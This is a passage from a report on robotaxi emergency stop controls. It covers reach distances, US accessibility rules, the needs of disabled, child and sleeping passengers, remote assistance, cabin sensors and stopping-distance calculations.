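|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling: 6 in forward, 36 in up, 8 in sideways | 23 in away: can reach | 25 in away: cannot reach | Both can reach if they sit bolt upright (19 in and 21 in away) |
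| Central screen: 28 in forward, 12 in up, 8 in sideways | 36 in away: cannot reach | 35 in away: cannot reach | Both can reach if they lean 30 degrees forward of vertical (20 in and 21 in away) |
| Beside the seat: 6 in forward, 10 in up, 5 in sideways | 16 in away: can reach | 14 in away: can reach | No change needed |

The difficulty of reaching the screen has little to do with body size. A tall man with a 31-inch reach, whose shoulder is 25 inches from his hips, would be 39 inches from the screen when sitting back, so he would have to lean forward too. All three passengers must lean forward to touch the screen, so if hard braking locks the belt, none of them can reach it until the belt releases.

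The ceiling result is less certain. The child misses the button by less than two inches and might reach it with a stretch. But if the roof were four inches higher, as it might be in a van, the woman would also have to sit up to reach the button, and the child would be about two inches short even when upright. With the backrest reclined to 40 degrees, the ceiling button at its original height would be 29 inches from the woman's shoulder, while the control beside the seat would be 20 inches away.

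A control beside the seat is therefore the best of the three for someone sitting by a door, but a passenger in the middle seat would have to reach across a neighbour to use it, and an elbow or a bag might press it by accident. A maker could give the middle seat its own control and shape each button so that a stray elbow is unlikely to press it.

A badly placed screen matters much less if the passenger can ask by phone or aloud for the car to pull over. But not every car accepts spoken requests, and the phone that booked the ride may be in a bag on the floor or belong to a passenger who has just collapsed. A ten-year-old riding with that passenger would then need a control in the car.

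### What buses, buildings and lifts require

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) Accessibility Specifications for Transportation Vehicles* (1991) sets the binding US rules for accessible buses and vans. If a vehicle is longer than 22 feet and passengers can choose among several stops, it must have a stop-request control next to the wheelchair position. The control must be 15 to 48 inches above the floor, and a passenger must be able to work it with one hand, without a tight grip, a pinch or a twist of the wrist, using no more than 5 pounds of force (22 newtons). The system must confirm the request with a sound and a visual signal.

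The stop-request button on a bus only tells the driver that someone wants to get off. If passengers need to be able to reach that button, the case for a reachable emergency stop in a driverless car is at least as strong.

In 2016 the US Access Board, the federal agency that writes accessibility guidelines, proposed tighter limits. Its *Updated ADA Accessibility Guidelines for Buses and Vans* raise the minimum height to 24 inches and keep the maximum at 48. Controls at a wheelchair space must also be 24 to 36 inches from its rear edge, which puts them near the passenger's hands. The guidelines treat touchscreens as controls, so a maker could not avoid the limits by replacing a button with an on-screen icon.

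The U.S. Access Board's *ADA Accessibility Guidelines for Transportation Vehicles* (2016) would suit a robotaxi better than the binding rules because they cover any passenger control at a wheelchair space, even in a short van. However, according to the guidelines, nobody has to follow them until the Department of Transportation adopts them. In August 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations still had the older figures.

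Building standards set the same 15-to-48-inch range and the same limit on force, according to the U.S. Access Board's *Guide to the ADA Accessibility Standards*. They also lower the maximum height when a person has to reach far over an obstacle. It falls to 44 inches if someone has to reach forward more than 20 inches across a counter, and to 46 inches if someone has to reach sideways more than 10 inches over an obstacle. A robotaxi has similar obstacles, such as an armrest, a suitcase or another passenger's knees.

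Lift buttons must meet these requirements too, and makers may not recess them. The Access Board notes that raised or flush buttons are easier to use, and that pressing a control with a closed fist is a good but optional test. Someone with stiff fingers can often hit a raised button with a knuckle. A small touchscreen icon would fail the fist test if it required a precise tap.

| Rule | Height above the floor | Other requirements | Does it bind a robotaxi? |
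|---|---|---|---|
| FMVSS No. 101 | No figure | A belted driver can work the listed hand controls | Yes, but not for passenger controls |
| US bus and van rules, 1991 | 15 to 48 in | Beside the wheelchair position; one hand; 5 lb of force at most | No, the stop-request rule applies only to vehicles over 22 ft |
| US bus and van guidelines, 2016 | 24 to 48 in | 24 to 36 in from the rear of the wheelchair space; one hand; 5 lb at most | No, the Department of Transportation has not adopted them |
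| US building standards, including lifts | 15 to 48 in | One hand; 5 lb at most; no recessed lift buttons | No, they apply to buildings |

*Regulation No. 107*, from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets international rules for buses and coaches with more than eight passenger seats (categories M2 and M3). It does not cover a car with two or four seats.

The US exemption for short vehicles probably made sense when they all had drivers. When the U.S. Access Board explained why a vehicle of 22 feet or less needs only one wheelchair space, it noted that such vehicles mostly provide "demand responsive" service. According to federal guidance reproduced by CustomsMobile, a service is demand responsive if passengers have to request it, typically by phone. A robotaxi hailed through an app seems to fit. A passenger in a dial-a-ride van can tell the driver to stop, but a driverless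 van of the same size has nobody on board to tell, so the reason for the exemption no longer holds.

For children's reach, the Access Board recommends heights of 16 to 44 inches for ages 9 to 12, 18 to 40 inches for ages 5 to 8, and 20 to 36 inches for ages 3 and 4. A control between 24 and 36 inches above the floor would probably suit nearly everyone, since it falls within all three ranges and both ranges for buses. If the seat in the worked example is 14 inches above the floor, the control beside it is at 24 inches, the screen is at 26 and the ceiling button is at 50. Only the ceiling button is too high, but the screen is too far forward.

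These ranges come from buildings and buses. A low car seat changes the angle of the arm, so makers would still have to test a control with belted passengers of different sizes.

### A wheelchair user in a fixed position

Few robotaxi designers have had to decide where a wheelchair user's stop button should go, because hardly any driverless cars can carry someone in a wheelchair. Zoox's van cannot, and no wheelchair-accessible car currently meets Waymo's specifications, according to Streetsblog USA's *Waymo's Nevada Rollout Violates Accessibility Law, Disability Activist Claims* (2026). One difficulty is the bulky battery under an electric car's floor, which gets in the way of a ramp.

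Nevada requires driverless car companies to provide a wheelchair-accessible vehicle on request, but most do this by paying a company with human drivers. In August 2026, Kelsey Maurine Brickl, who uses a powered wheelchair, petitioned the state to halt Waymo's launch there because it had not arranged an alternative. Waymo told Streetsblog USA that it would comply with the requirements. A human-driven van would give Brickl a ride and a driver to speak to, but she still could not use the driverless car.

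For now, wheelchair users generally have to move to an ordinary seat to ride in a robotaxi. On public buses and vans, the operator must leave that choice to the rider, according to the Federal Transit Administration. After the transfer, the worked example may overestimate how far the rider can reach. Someone with weak trunk muscles may be unable to lean 30 degrees forward or to sit up again. The central screen would then be out of reach even with the belt unlocked.

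When makers do build a robotaxi with a wheelchair position, a passenger there will be even less able to move towards a control. The binding federal rules require the straps or clamps that hold a wheelchair to limit its movement to two inches in any direction. A stop button that is a foot out of reach when the trip begins will stay about that far out of reach until somebody releases the chair.

The standard wheelchair space is 48 inches long and 30 inches wide. Access Board guidance for buildings, reproduced by Corada, shows a wheelchair user's sideways reach as a circle with a 24-inch radius centered on this space, so the reach extends only to the front edge. A screen one foot further forward would be 12 inches out of reach.

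The position in the 2016 guidelines works much better. A control 36 inches from the rear of the space is 12 inches ahead of its middle. If the control is on the side wall, it is 15 inches to the side, which puts it √(12² + 15²), or about 19 inches, from the middle. Every other permitted position along that wall is closer. A strap, an armrest or a joystick could get in the way, and some people can use only one hand, so a control on each side would be better than one.

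In a vehicle 22 feet long or less, the wheelchair may face backward against a padded barrier. A passenger in that position would have a dashboard screen behind their head and could neither read nor touch it.

A ceiling button would be no better. A short accessible van needs at least 56 inches of headroom between the lift or ramp and the wheelchair position, so a button on a ceiling of that height would be 8 inches above the 48-inch limit. A wheelchair user in a UNECE (1999) proposal is about 53 inches tall when seated, so the button would be only three inches above their head, but many people who can work a control in front of their chest cannot raise an arm that high.

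### Seats that face each other

Zoox's van has four inward-facing seats, according to Gorge News Center's *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026). The screen at every seat and the call button above each row suit this layout, because a single panel at one end of the cabin would be behind the people on one bench and out of reach of those on the other.

A shared control halfway between the benches could be awkward for everyone to reach. If facing passengers' hips were 56 inches apart, a button on the side wall midway between them would be 28 inches in front of each person's hips. That is as far forward as the central screen in the worked example, so people on both benches would have to lean.

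Hard braking pushes a forward-facing passenger into the belt, which locks, and a backward-facing passenger into the backrest. It also pulls the backward-facing passenger's outstretched arm back towards them. When the van brakes at half the acceleration of gravity, that pull equals half the weight of the arm. A healthy adult can overcome it, but a frail passenger may struggle to keep a finger on a screen in front of them. A control next to the thigh avoids most of this problem. Zoox built its van to drive in either direction, so the controls on each bench have to work whether the passengers are facing forward or backward.

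Federal regulators have been slow to consider this layout. NHTSA limited its 2019 notice on cars without manual controls to ordinary seating and left "campfire" seating and vehicles that drive in both directions for later.

### Finding the control

A passenger can fail to find a button that is well within reach. Deng and He (2026), in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, describe how this happened to one of them in China. The car began driving so slowly that the researcher panicked and wanted to stop it and get out, but no emergency button was clearly visible. Eventually the researcher noticed a phone icon on the screen and called customer service, and a remote safety driver took over and stopped the car.

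Deng and He interviewed 18 robotaxi users by voice call in October and November 2025, averaging about 55 minutes each. By January 2026 they had also taken 22 rides themselves in three Chinese cities, using Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide, and recorded each ride in a diary. After the frightening ride, they began looking specifically at the emergency controls and instructions.

The researchers found that some cars did not show the safety video on every trip, and that its text was small, "cute" in style and hard to read even for someone looking for it. The instructions in the video were to press an emergency button to release the door, but those on a door sign were to pull the handle twice. The cars carried emergency hammers without clear instructions for using them. In Pony.ai cars, an SOS button was above the front passenger seat, where it was easy to miss, and the researchers could find nothing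 in the car that explained or even mentioned it.

One interviewee assumed the car had some emergency control but had not seen one. Another wanted a physical button to call for rescue, because a request sent over the network might not get through.

The interviews cannot show how often passengers fail to find a control, because the participants do not represent all riders or all companies. All 18 were between 19 and 29, and 16 had used Apollo Go. Older people and those with poor eyesight would probably find small text harder to read. The researcher's own experience is still useful, because even someone who studied robotaxi design could not find the right control when frightened.

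Pony.ai's SOS button is also hard to see and hard to reach. Suppose the car had the dimensions used in the worked example, with the front seats 36 inches ahead of the back seats and the button 6 inches ahead of the front passenger's hips. A small woman sitting directly behind would be about 37 inches from the button even when leaning forward, 12 inches beyond her reach, so she would have to undo her belt. The button is much more useful to someone in the front seat, where passengers in some Chinese robotaxis may sit.

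US rules do more to help drivers find controls. FMVSS No. 101 requires a specified symbol or word next to each listed control. The label generally has to look upright to the driver and stand out from its background, and for some controls it must be able to light up with the headlamps. Makers may choose their own symbols for unlisted controls, so one company can mark a stop control with a red octagon while another uses the letters SOS, and both can make the label as small as they like.

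Bus rules give passengers more help than FMVSS No. 101 does. The Code of Federal Regulations requires signs for priority seats to have capital letters at least five-eighths of an inch high, in strong contrast with the background. Corada's *Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) Accessibility Guidelines for Transportation Vehicles* (2016) would also require the light that confirms a stop request to be visible from every wheelchair space and every priority seat for passengers with disabilities. A robotaxi could follow both rules at little cost. A cabin with facing benches would also need two labels on any shared ceiling button, because a single label would be upside down for half the passengers.

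Buttons in the same place can do different things in different cars. Passengers press the ceiling button in a Cybercab to ask it to pull over, but the one in a Zoox van calls staff. A person who has learned to use one may press the other and wait for the wrong response.

People tend to push a flat button and pull a handle, and under stress they are likely to do whatever a control's shape suggests. The Cybercab's door lever looks like a way to open the door, so a passenger who has not read the instructions is unlikely to try it for an emergency stop. A separate push button labeled "stop", for stopping in the lane, would be easier to recognize.

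Touch can help a passenger who cannot look for long or cannot see at all. Motional gave the three buttons beneath its passenger screens different shapes to help people with impaired vision tell them apart, according to its *Wait For Me* (2022). They would also help sighted passengers in the dark or in smoke. Different shapes would help most if companies agreed on one shape for the stop button, so that riders did not have to learn a new one in each car.

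Instructions are a weaker solution, but they cost little. One of Deng and He's interviewees suggested that the app explain the emergency controls while the passenger waits for the car. That would reach the person who booked the ride, though perhaps not their friends or children. The car could repeat the message aloud after everyone has fastened their belts, and light up each stop control as it does so.

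A maker could use a parked car to test whether passengers can find and reach the stop control. It would need people of different sizes, including children and wheelchair users, who had never ridden in the car. Each would fasten their belt, sit back and try to use the control without hints. They could then try again with the shoulder belts locked and the cabin lights off.

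## Passengers who cannot use a button

Some passengers would be unable to stop the car even if it had a large, clearly marked stop button beside every seat. A blind passenger may not know the button is there, and someone with paralysed hands may be unable to press it. Others could press it but won't, because they are asleep, too young to recognise the danger, or too overwhelmed to decide what to do. A passenger having a stroke may not realise anything is wrong.

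A taxi driver can help many passengers who cannot use a button by glancing in the mirror and pulling over. In a robotaxi, these passengers depend on a substitute for the button, such as a spoken command or a cabin sensor, or on staff watching remotely.

### Six emergencies in a headset

In Britain, the Department for Transport's *User requirements to enable passengers of automated passenger services (APS) to perform journey tasks* (2025) examined what passengers would have to do if something went wrong in a self-driving taxi. The research agency Lacuna ran the study with Loughborough University and recruited 91 people from the English Midlands, including ten children who came with their parents. Eleven participants had impaired hearing, ten had a physical impairment, five had impaired vision and one had a speech impairment. Ten reported ADHD and seven reported autism.

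Participants wore a virtual-reality headset and sat in a simulated taxi, either alone with a moderator or in a group of four. Each of them met three of these six emergencies:

- A stranger tries to open the door at a red light.
- A fellow passenger is on the floor, saying they feel unwell.
- The taxi drives past the library where the passenger wanted to get out.
- Flooding and a barricade block the road.
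- The taxi catches fire and its doors do not open.
- Another vehicle hits the taxi from behind at a red light.

Each scene lasted 10 to 15 seconds, and the researchers repeated it so that people could take it in. The moderator asked what was happening, what the participant would have to do, and whether they could do it alone. Participants could wave their hand controllers, but the researchers had switched off the control functions, so nobody could press a virtual stop button. The study therefore collected needs and opinions, but did not measure how quickly anyone responded or how many people could have stopped the car.

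The researchers combined the answers into a sequence of six stages. The table compares what the driver does in an ordinary taxi with an example of how a passenger might fail without a driver.

| Stage | What a taxi driver does | How a passenger alone might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Notices the problem and warns the passenger | A deaf passenger misses a spoken alarm |
| Assessment | Judges how serious it is | A blind passenger cannot see what the stranger at the door is doing |
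| Decision | Chooses whether to stop, stay or leave | A child has no adult to ask |
| Using the controls | Stops the car and unlocks the doors | Someone with very weak hands cannot press the button |
| Communication | Calls the emergency services and talks to other people | Someone with a speech impairment cannot make the operator understand |
| Aftermath | Helps the passenger to continue the journey | Someone who never uses a smartphone cannot book another ride |

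A better stop button helps only at the fourth stage, and many of the passengers described in this section have trouble at an earlier stage.

Of the 83 people who filled in a questionnaire afterwards, 82 percent agreed that they had felt a sense of "being there". This probably made their answers more practical than replies to a written survey. But the researchers had made the fire look like a cartoon to avoid distressing people, and anyone could pause a scene by lifting the headset, so people who stayed calm may not do so in a real fire.

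The results for individual groups rest on very few people. Each participant encountered half the scenarios, so on average only two or three of the five with impaired vision would have encountered each scenario. Participants also tended to talk about what other people might need, so some suggestions for deaf passengers may have come from hearing participants. The researchers found that older participants talked more than younger ones in the group sessions, which may have skewed the findings towards older people's concerns.

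The study also left out some of the people least able to use a button. Participants had to be able to use public transport independently, except for children, who came with a parent. The researchers excluded people with dementia, because they might have confused the simulation with reality, and people taking medicine that could slow their reactions. These precautions were sensible for an experiment with headsets, but robotaxis will carry such passengers.

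### What passengers asked for

The Department for Transport ranked passengers' needs and put clear information about what was happening first. Second was a safe way out of the vehicle, and the emergency stop button was listed under this need. That makes sense, since few people would want to stop in traffic unless they also wanted to leave. The ranking does not include counts, so readers cannot tell how far ahead the first need was.

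The task analyses, which break each emergency into steps, include different stop controls for different groups. The proposed controls for people with impaired vision are a spoken stop command, because physical controls may be hard to find, and a raised or textured button near the seat. For people with impaired hearing, the proposed button has flashing lights around it. Older passengers might need a short instruction, such as "Press the red button to stop the vehicle", shown on a screen or read aloud. Participants with physical impairments worried more about what would happen after the stop, especially whether they could get out.

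Four participants said they never used smartphones or the internet. They preferred familiar ways of getting help, and one said he would knock on the window in case someone outside could help. For them, a physical button is better than an icon if it looks like something they have used before.

Neurodivergent participants, including people with autism or ADHD, often described having too much to process. One of them, Steve, listed the demands on his attention in the flood scene: friends talking, water all around, a barrier ahead and no driver. Separate controls for stopping, pulling over, locking the doors and calling staff would give him four more things to think about. He might do better with one large control that starts a simple sequence, as long as the car or a member of staff then makes the choices.

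But another neurodivergent participant, Salma, wanted to phone someone herself, using a number printed on the car, and did not want to rely on a button that "sends a signal". Ryan, who has ADHD, said he might need to get out of a car in which other passengers could safely wait. A single design for "neurodivergent passengers" would fail at least one of these people. Letting passengers save their preferences in advance, as the study suggests, would help more, but only for the person who booked the ride.

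Stopping is also the wrong response to some of the emergencies. When the stranger tried the door, participants considered locking it, getting out on the other side or telling the car to drive away. A stop control would have kept the car where it was. Passengers who cannot assess the scene themselves need help deciding whether to stop, as well as a way to stop the car.

### Speaking to the car

Speech is an alternative for someone who cannot find or press a button, and most of the blind and low-vision people in *Designing for Dignity while Driving* preferred it. Researchers at Queensland University of Technology took 16 participants, in six small groups, on a drive through city and suburban streets. Their average age was 56, and seven were totally blind. To imitate a driverless car, a human drove the people carrier without talking to them. After 50 minutes on the road, each group spent another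 50 minutes in a laboratory discussing how a car should communicate with them.

Participants valued speech because they already used it every day with phones and screen readers, and several took pride in how well they could follow spoken information. They also wanted to ask questions, and one would have liked to ask the car "what just happened?" after it suddenly braked hard. A good answer could prevent a needless stop by telling the passenger what a sighted person would have seen, such as a cyclist swerving in front of the car.

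Participants found constant announcements stressful, and one saw no purpose in a warning "unless I have to do something about it". In an emergency, a warning is more useful to a blind passenger if it includes how to respond, such as "Smoke in the cabin, say stop to stop the car" instead of just "Smoke in the cabin".

Two participants pointed out that voice commands fail in a noisy car and for passengers who are both deaf and blind. They also fail for someone who is choking on smoke or does not speak a language the system supports. Speech recognition tends to make more mistakes with slurred speech, a common sign of a stroke. If the software runs on a distant server, losing the mobile connection disables the command.

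There is little evidence from people with impaired speech, who would have the most trouble with spoken commands. The Department for Transport's research included one such participant. Its researchers warned that someone with both ADHD and a speech impediment might talk about their ADHD and not mention their discomfort with voice-activated technology.

A maker could prevent some of these failures by having the car's own computer recognise a few short words, such as "stop" and "help", without a wake-up phrase or an internet connection. The car would still need another method for passengers who cannot speak clearly.

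### Passengers who cannot hear

A deaf passenger may not hear a car's voice system, and the system may not recognize their speech. In the medical scenario, a hearing-impaired participant named Simon said he would have to tell anyone he contacted that he could not hear very well. Participants with impaired hearing asked for real-time text and instructional videos, and the Department for Transport proposed subtitles on the intercom.

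Research on deaf people and driverless cars has covered pedestrians. *Towards Inclusive External Human-Machine Interface* (2026), for example, explores how a vehicle's external visual and auditory signals affect deaf and hard-of-hearing people. A light that warns pedestrians the car is about to move does not help a deaf passenger who wants it to stop. The 11 hearing-impaired participants in the British study are therefore an important source on deaf riders, even though none had to contact an operator.

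*When Stopping Fails* (2026) argues that communication with passengers must work in both directions and through more than one sense. A text conversation on the seat screen would meet both conditions for most deaf riders, especially with large ready-made replies such as "I am deaf" and "Stop the car". Staff at Zoox and Waymo speak to riders over the car's speakers. Without a text conversation, a deaf passenger with closed eyes will not answer, and the assistant may think they are unconscious.

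### Marks that a hand can find

Touch can replace sight and hearing if the message is simple. In the laboratory session of *Designing for Dignity while Driving*, participants handled six objects representing different touch signals, including a small vibrating motor, a heat pad and a lump of modelling clay. They generally preferred plain physical marks to signals that changed during the ride. One worried about spending too long memorising what different vibrations meant. Another joked that a warm surface would make people think something was on fire.

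Braille labels would not be enough either. A participant who teaches said most children rely much more on speech once they leave school. A large raised shape would help more people, including those who lost their sight late in life and never learned Braille.

The researchers also filmed participants running their hands over the doors, the handles and the seats beside them before settling down. This suggests that a good place for a stop control is on the door near the handle, where a blind passenger's hand is likely to go anyway. The control would have to require a deliberate press, so that a passenger exploring by touch would not stop the car by accident. The Cybercab's door lever partly meets this condition, because a light pull does nothing during a ride.

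The evidence is limited because the participants knew there was a human driver and none of them had to stop the vehicle. They had also all lived independently with impaired sight for some time, and people who have recently lost their sight may search a cabin less methodically. Raised marks do not help passengers who cannot move their hands.

### The passenger's phone, and someone else's

A phone's advantage over controls built into the car is that its owner has already adapted it. A blind person's phone reads the screen aloud. Someone who cannot use their hands may control a phone with a head switch or eye movements, and a pull-over icon in the app may be the only stop control they can work. Car makers could also include a socket for the adaptive switches that many disabled people already own.

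The passenger's phone may have a flat battery or no signal, or be out of reach in a bag. Even when the phone works, the passenger has to unlock it, open the app and find the right command. The app does not help people who do not use smartphones, who may be riding in a car that a relative booked.

A parent or carer could instead follow the trip from home, and might be able to speak to the passenger or request a stop. The Department for Transport cites a 2019 study by Schräder, which recommended that children and impaired people who depend on others travel with a companion. The companion would request the ride, oversee their dealings with the vehicle and make sure they got out safely. A carer at home can request the ride and oversee some of those dealings, but cannot help the passenger out of the car.

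A remote carer may be driving, asleep or in a meeting when the emergency happens, and a map on a phone does not show smoke. Stopping the car could add to the danger, because a seven-year-old might be left alone on an unfamiliar street, or a person with dementia might open the door and walk off.

Giving the carer a live view from the cabin camera would solve part of the problem but reduce the passenger's privacy. Many disabled adults would reasonably object to having a relative watch them travel. One participant in *Designing for Dignity while Driving* suggested that he could call Aira, a service whose staff describe a blind person's surroundings, and let them look through the car's cameras. This arrangement is better because the passenger decides when the call begins and ends. Carers should also have access only when the passenger allows it, unless the passenger is a young child or cannot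 make the decision.

### Children without an adult

Children took part in the British study only in groups that included a parent, so it doesn't show how a child would behave alone. Those aged 8 to 17 said they would feel vulnerable with no parent or driver in the car, and they wanted a live operator to tell them what to do. Hugo, who was 12, thought there should be a minimum age for travelling alone and that he should not let the stranger in. A child who reasons this way with a parent present may still open the door when alone and frightened.

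An incident in California shows how remote supervision of teenagers can work in practice. On 6 July 2026, a Waymo employee watching through the cabin camera of a car in San Mateo saw two 15-year-old boys who seemed to be drunk and firing a gun out of the window. The company told the boys that the car was having problems and disabled it in a shopping-centre car park, according to Fox LA's *Teens detained in California after drinking alcohol, shooting toy guns in Waymo* (2026). Police approached with their weapons raised. They found an open container of alcohol and a toy gun that shot water beads, and handed the boys over to their parents.

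The employee noticed the danger and stopped the car, as an absent parent would want. But the camera image led staff to report a toy as a firearm, and even to describe its "recoil", and that mistake put two children in front of armed officers. Police told NPR that the boys had every right to get out before officers arrived (*Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns*, 2026). If they had got out holding the toy, the misunderstanding could have ended much worse.

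In the other case, a Santa Monica resident saw three boys taking selfies while sitting on the open window ledges of a moving Waymo. She alerted the company, but the car kept going, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo reports teen riders for bad behavior and delivers them to the police* (2026).

A simple automatic rule might have protected those boys better than a person watching a screen. They almost certainly weren't wearing their seat belts properly, and a car can easily detect an open window combined with an unfastened belt. Tesla already designs its robotaxis to park when a belt comes undone. Other companies could do the same, after a short warning, when a child is travelling alone.

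### Sleeping riders and the people who check on them

Passengers who fall asleep are the best available test of whether remote staff can act for someone who cannot. Ditto Kasendar fell asleep in a Waymo in Los Angeles. A remote assistant repeatedly tried to wake him through the speakers, then called 911. Firefighters opened the door nearly an hour after his six-minute trip had ended, according to his account in the Los Angeles Times article *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders*.

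Austin's emergency services call these riders "sleepers". They received 99 such calls in Waymo's first nine months in the city, about one every three days. They took about three of the passengers to hospital, and the others probably needed someone to wake them. Austin officials told a public meeting that San Francisco had 250 similar incidents in 2025. The companies do not publish figures, so nobody outside them can work out how often this happens per ride.

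The assistants can look through the interior cameras and talk to the passenger, but they cannot shake the person's shoulder or feel for a pulse. If they cannot tell whether the person is breathing, Austin's dispatchers treat the call as a possible heart attack. This is the right decision on the information they have, because a person whose heart has stopped can suffer brain damage within minutes.

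Kasendar's long wait points to a different weakness, which is that staff may not realize something is wrong until a rider fails to get out at the destination. A rider who passes out two minutes into a 40-minute trip may look just like someone napping, and the car could drive them past a hospital on the way. Waymo says its staff access live video only occasionally, "in more urgent circumstances", so passengers can't assume that anyone is watching.

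Remote assistance also depends on somebody being free to answer. In a private meeting with federal regulators, officials from Austin and San Francisco complained that emergency workers had waited up to three minutes to reach Waymo's staff on a dedicated emergency line. In one San Francisco case the wait on that line was 53 minutes, according to Jalopnik's *Waymo's Confusion Around Emergency Vehicles Is Only Getting Worse*. Passengers use other channels and may get through faster, but no company has published how long they wait.

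The staff have had successes too. In December 2025, a woman on her way to a San Francisco hospital gave birth in the back of a Waymo. The car detected "unusual activity", and an assistant called to check on her and contacted 911. David Margines, a product director at Waymo, told the Los Angeles Times that its cars can be safer in an emergency than a taxi whose driver does not know how to respond. That may be true of a birth, when a calm, trained voice is valuable, but it is less convincing for an unconscious passenger, who needs physical help. Even an untrained driver could shake the passenger, roll them onto their side or drive them straight to a hospital.

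Companies could try harder to wake people before calling 911. Bright cabin lights, a vibrating seat and a blast of cold air would all take a few seconds, and would also work on deaf passengers. If the passenger still did not respond, staff would have better grounds for treating the case as an emergency.

### Sensors in the cabin

A sensor is the only substitute that could help someone who collapses alone during a trip, because it does not need the passenger to do anything. Its main difficulty is that passengers fall asleep far more often than they collapse, so many of its alarms could be false.

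Suppose a passenger collapses on one ride in 50,000, and a sensor detects every collapse but also raises a false alarm on one ride in 1,000. At 51,000 rides a day, Waymo's staff in California would receive about one real alarm and 51 false ones daily. About 2 percent of the alarms would be real, close to the share of Austin's sleepers who went to hospital. If every alarm stopped the car automatically, the sensor would cause 51 unnecessary stops a day to help one person. It would be better for each alarm to bring up the cabin video for a trained assistant, who could decide whether to stop the car.

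A more informative sensor would reduce the false alarms. Some ordinary cars have a small radar that can sense the movement of breathing to detect a child left behind. In a robotaxi, it could show Austin's dispatchers whether a passenger is breathing, which is what they most need to know. It would not catch every emergency, because people who have had a stroke or taken an overdose may still be breathing, at least at first.

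Sensors work better when they detect the hazard instead of the passenger's reaction to it. If the woman in the hypothetical smoke-filled robotaxi had been asleep, a camera would have shown a person resting, and the smell of smoke might not have woken her. A smoke detector would have sounded an alarm and could have stopped the car. It would have done the same for a blind, deaf or very young passenger, without filming anyone. Participants in the British study wanted the car to detect fire, flooding and collisions itself. This came only ninth in the ranking of 12 needs, but it should be much higher for people who cannot act.

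Cameras that monitor passengers' behaviour are a greater threat to privacy. Alessandro Acquisti, who studies privacy at the MIT Sloan School of Management, told NPR that companies might use a duty to protect people as a pretext for collecting identifiable data indiscriminately. But several participants in the British study wanted cameras in the cabin. Some women hoped they would deter an attacker, and some men wanted proof that they had behaved properly while helping a sick stranger. Companies could partly address both concerns by processing the video inside the car and deleting it soon after an uneventful trip.

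### Who has to act when the passenger cannot

Disability advocates argue that a company that removes the driver has to replace the driver's help, and that a button some passengers cannot use does not do so. A driver might have to put out a ramp and get a wheelchair user away from a fire. The Department for Transport notes that Britain's Disabled Persons Transport Advisory Committee has called for all taxi drivers to be trained to assist disabled passengers in an emergency. Britain's Equality Act 2010 also requires transport services to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people. The department commissioned its study partly to decide how much support to require from operators.

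Advocates also insist that disabled passengers be able to travel independently. The American Foundation for the Blind has asked for controls and information that let blind passengers act for themselves. A company could meet its duty cheaply by requiring disabled people to travel with a companion, or by refusing to carry them, but they would then lose the freedom that driverless cars are supposed to give them.

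The operators present their role mainly as connecting people to help. Waymo told a US senator that it has specialised agents who coordinate with the emergency services, and that riders can call 911 or contact its support staff through the in-car screen. Zoox riders can press an emergency call button, and staff then contact the emergency services if necessary. Both arrangements depend on the passenger asking for help. If the passenger cannot ask, the company has to notice the problem, and public employees usually have to deal with it.

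The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith says that local governments are "massively subsidizing" the development of automated driving. He argues that when somebody else takes on the responsibility, the company loses much of its incentive to act. Taxi drivers also call ambulances at public expense, but they would normally try to wake a sleeping passenger first, so most of Austin's 99 calls resulted from having no driver.

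According to the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs, a common carrier must give first aid to a passenger once it "knows or has reason to know" that they are ill or injured, and must look after them until someone else can. Common carriers are businesses that transport the public, such as bus and taxi companies. If courts apply this duty to robotaxis, much will depend on whether a company has reason to know about a collapse that its camera records but nobody is watching. A narrow reading of "reason to know" would give companies an incentive not to monitor their cameras.

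Regulators could require operators to notice signs of trouble without relying on a passenger to report them. The car would have to detect smoke and respond to it. Staff would have to check on anyone who had not got out within, say, two minutes of arriving, and answer emergency calls within a fixed time. A passenger with epilepsy or diabetes could ask for closer monitoring when booking, so the company would not have to watch everybody.

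Operators could also wake more sleeping passengers themselves. They already pay gig workers to close car doors that passengers have left open. If radar showed that a sleeping passenger was breathing normally, the company could send one of its own trained employees instead of an ambulance. It should not send a gig worker, because a passenger who wakes to find a stranger opening the door may have good reason to be afraid.

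## Whether a passenger can act in time

A passenger who is awake, sees the danger and has a stop button within reach can still press it too late. At 30 mph, a car needs about 150 feet to stop even if the passenger reacts quickly and the car brakes hard, and in many collisions the danger appears closer than that. A stop control is more useful when the car repeats a mistake or the danger is inside the cabin, because the passenger usually has longer to act.

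### What takes up the time

A passenger's response time runs from the first sign of danger until they have pressed the emergency stop or brake. In that time they have to notice the sign, judge what it means, decide to intervene and reach for the control. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues describe a similar sequence for drivers in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), except that drivers also have to return their hands and feet to the wheel and pedals.

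If a car is failing to slow for a barrier, a passenger who is watching the road with her hand near the stop button might take two seconds to respond: half a second to notice the problem, half a second to judge it, 0.3 seconds to decide, half a second to reach the button and 0.2 seconds to press it. A passenger who is reading a message might take five seconds: two to look up, 1.2 to work out what is wrong, 0.8 to decide, 0.8 to find and reach the button, and 0.2 to press it.

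In this invented example, moving the button closer would save the second passenger at most one of his five seconds, because it shortens only the reaching and pressing. To save him more time, the car would have to warn him.

A passenger who doubts the danger is real may take far longer to decide. The woman in the hypothetical smoke-filled robotaxi waited because the smell could have come from a lorry in front.

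### How far the car travels

The distance the car covers between the first sign of danger and a standstill is:

distance = speed × (response time + system delay) + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

The system delay is the time between the press and the brakes taking hold. Until then the car keeps its speed, so the distance it travels before braking grows in proportion to speed. The braking distance grows with the square of speed.

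The table assumes a system delay of half a second, which would suit a true emergency stop. Braking at 3 m/s² is firm but ordinary, while 7 m/s² is a hard stop on a dry road. At 30 mph, or 13.4 metres per second, a car whose passenger takes two seconds to respond travels 13.4 × 2.5, or 33.5 metres, before the brakes act. Hard braking adds 13.4² ÷ 14, or nearly 13 metres, for a total of about 46 metres (152 feet).

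| Speed | Response time | Braking at 3 m/s² | Braking at 7 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 2 seconds | 208 ft (4.7 s) | 152 ft (3.5 s) |
| 30 mph | 5 seconds | 340 ft (7.7 s) | 284 ft (6.5 s) |
| 65 mph | 2 seconds | 700 ft (7.3 s) | 436 ft (4.6 s) |
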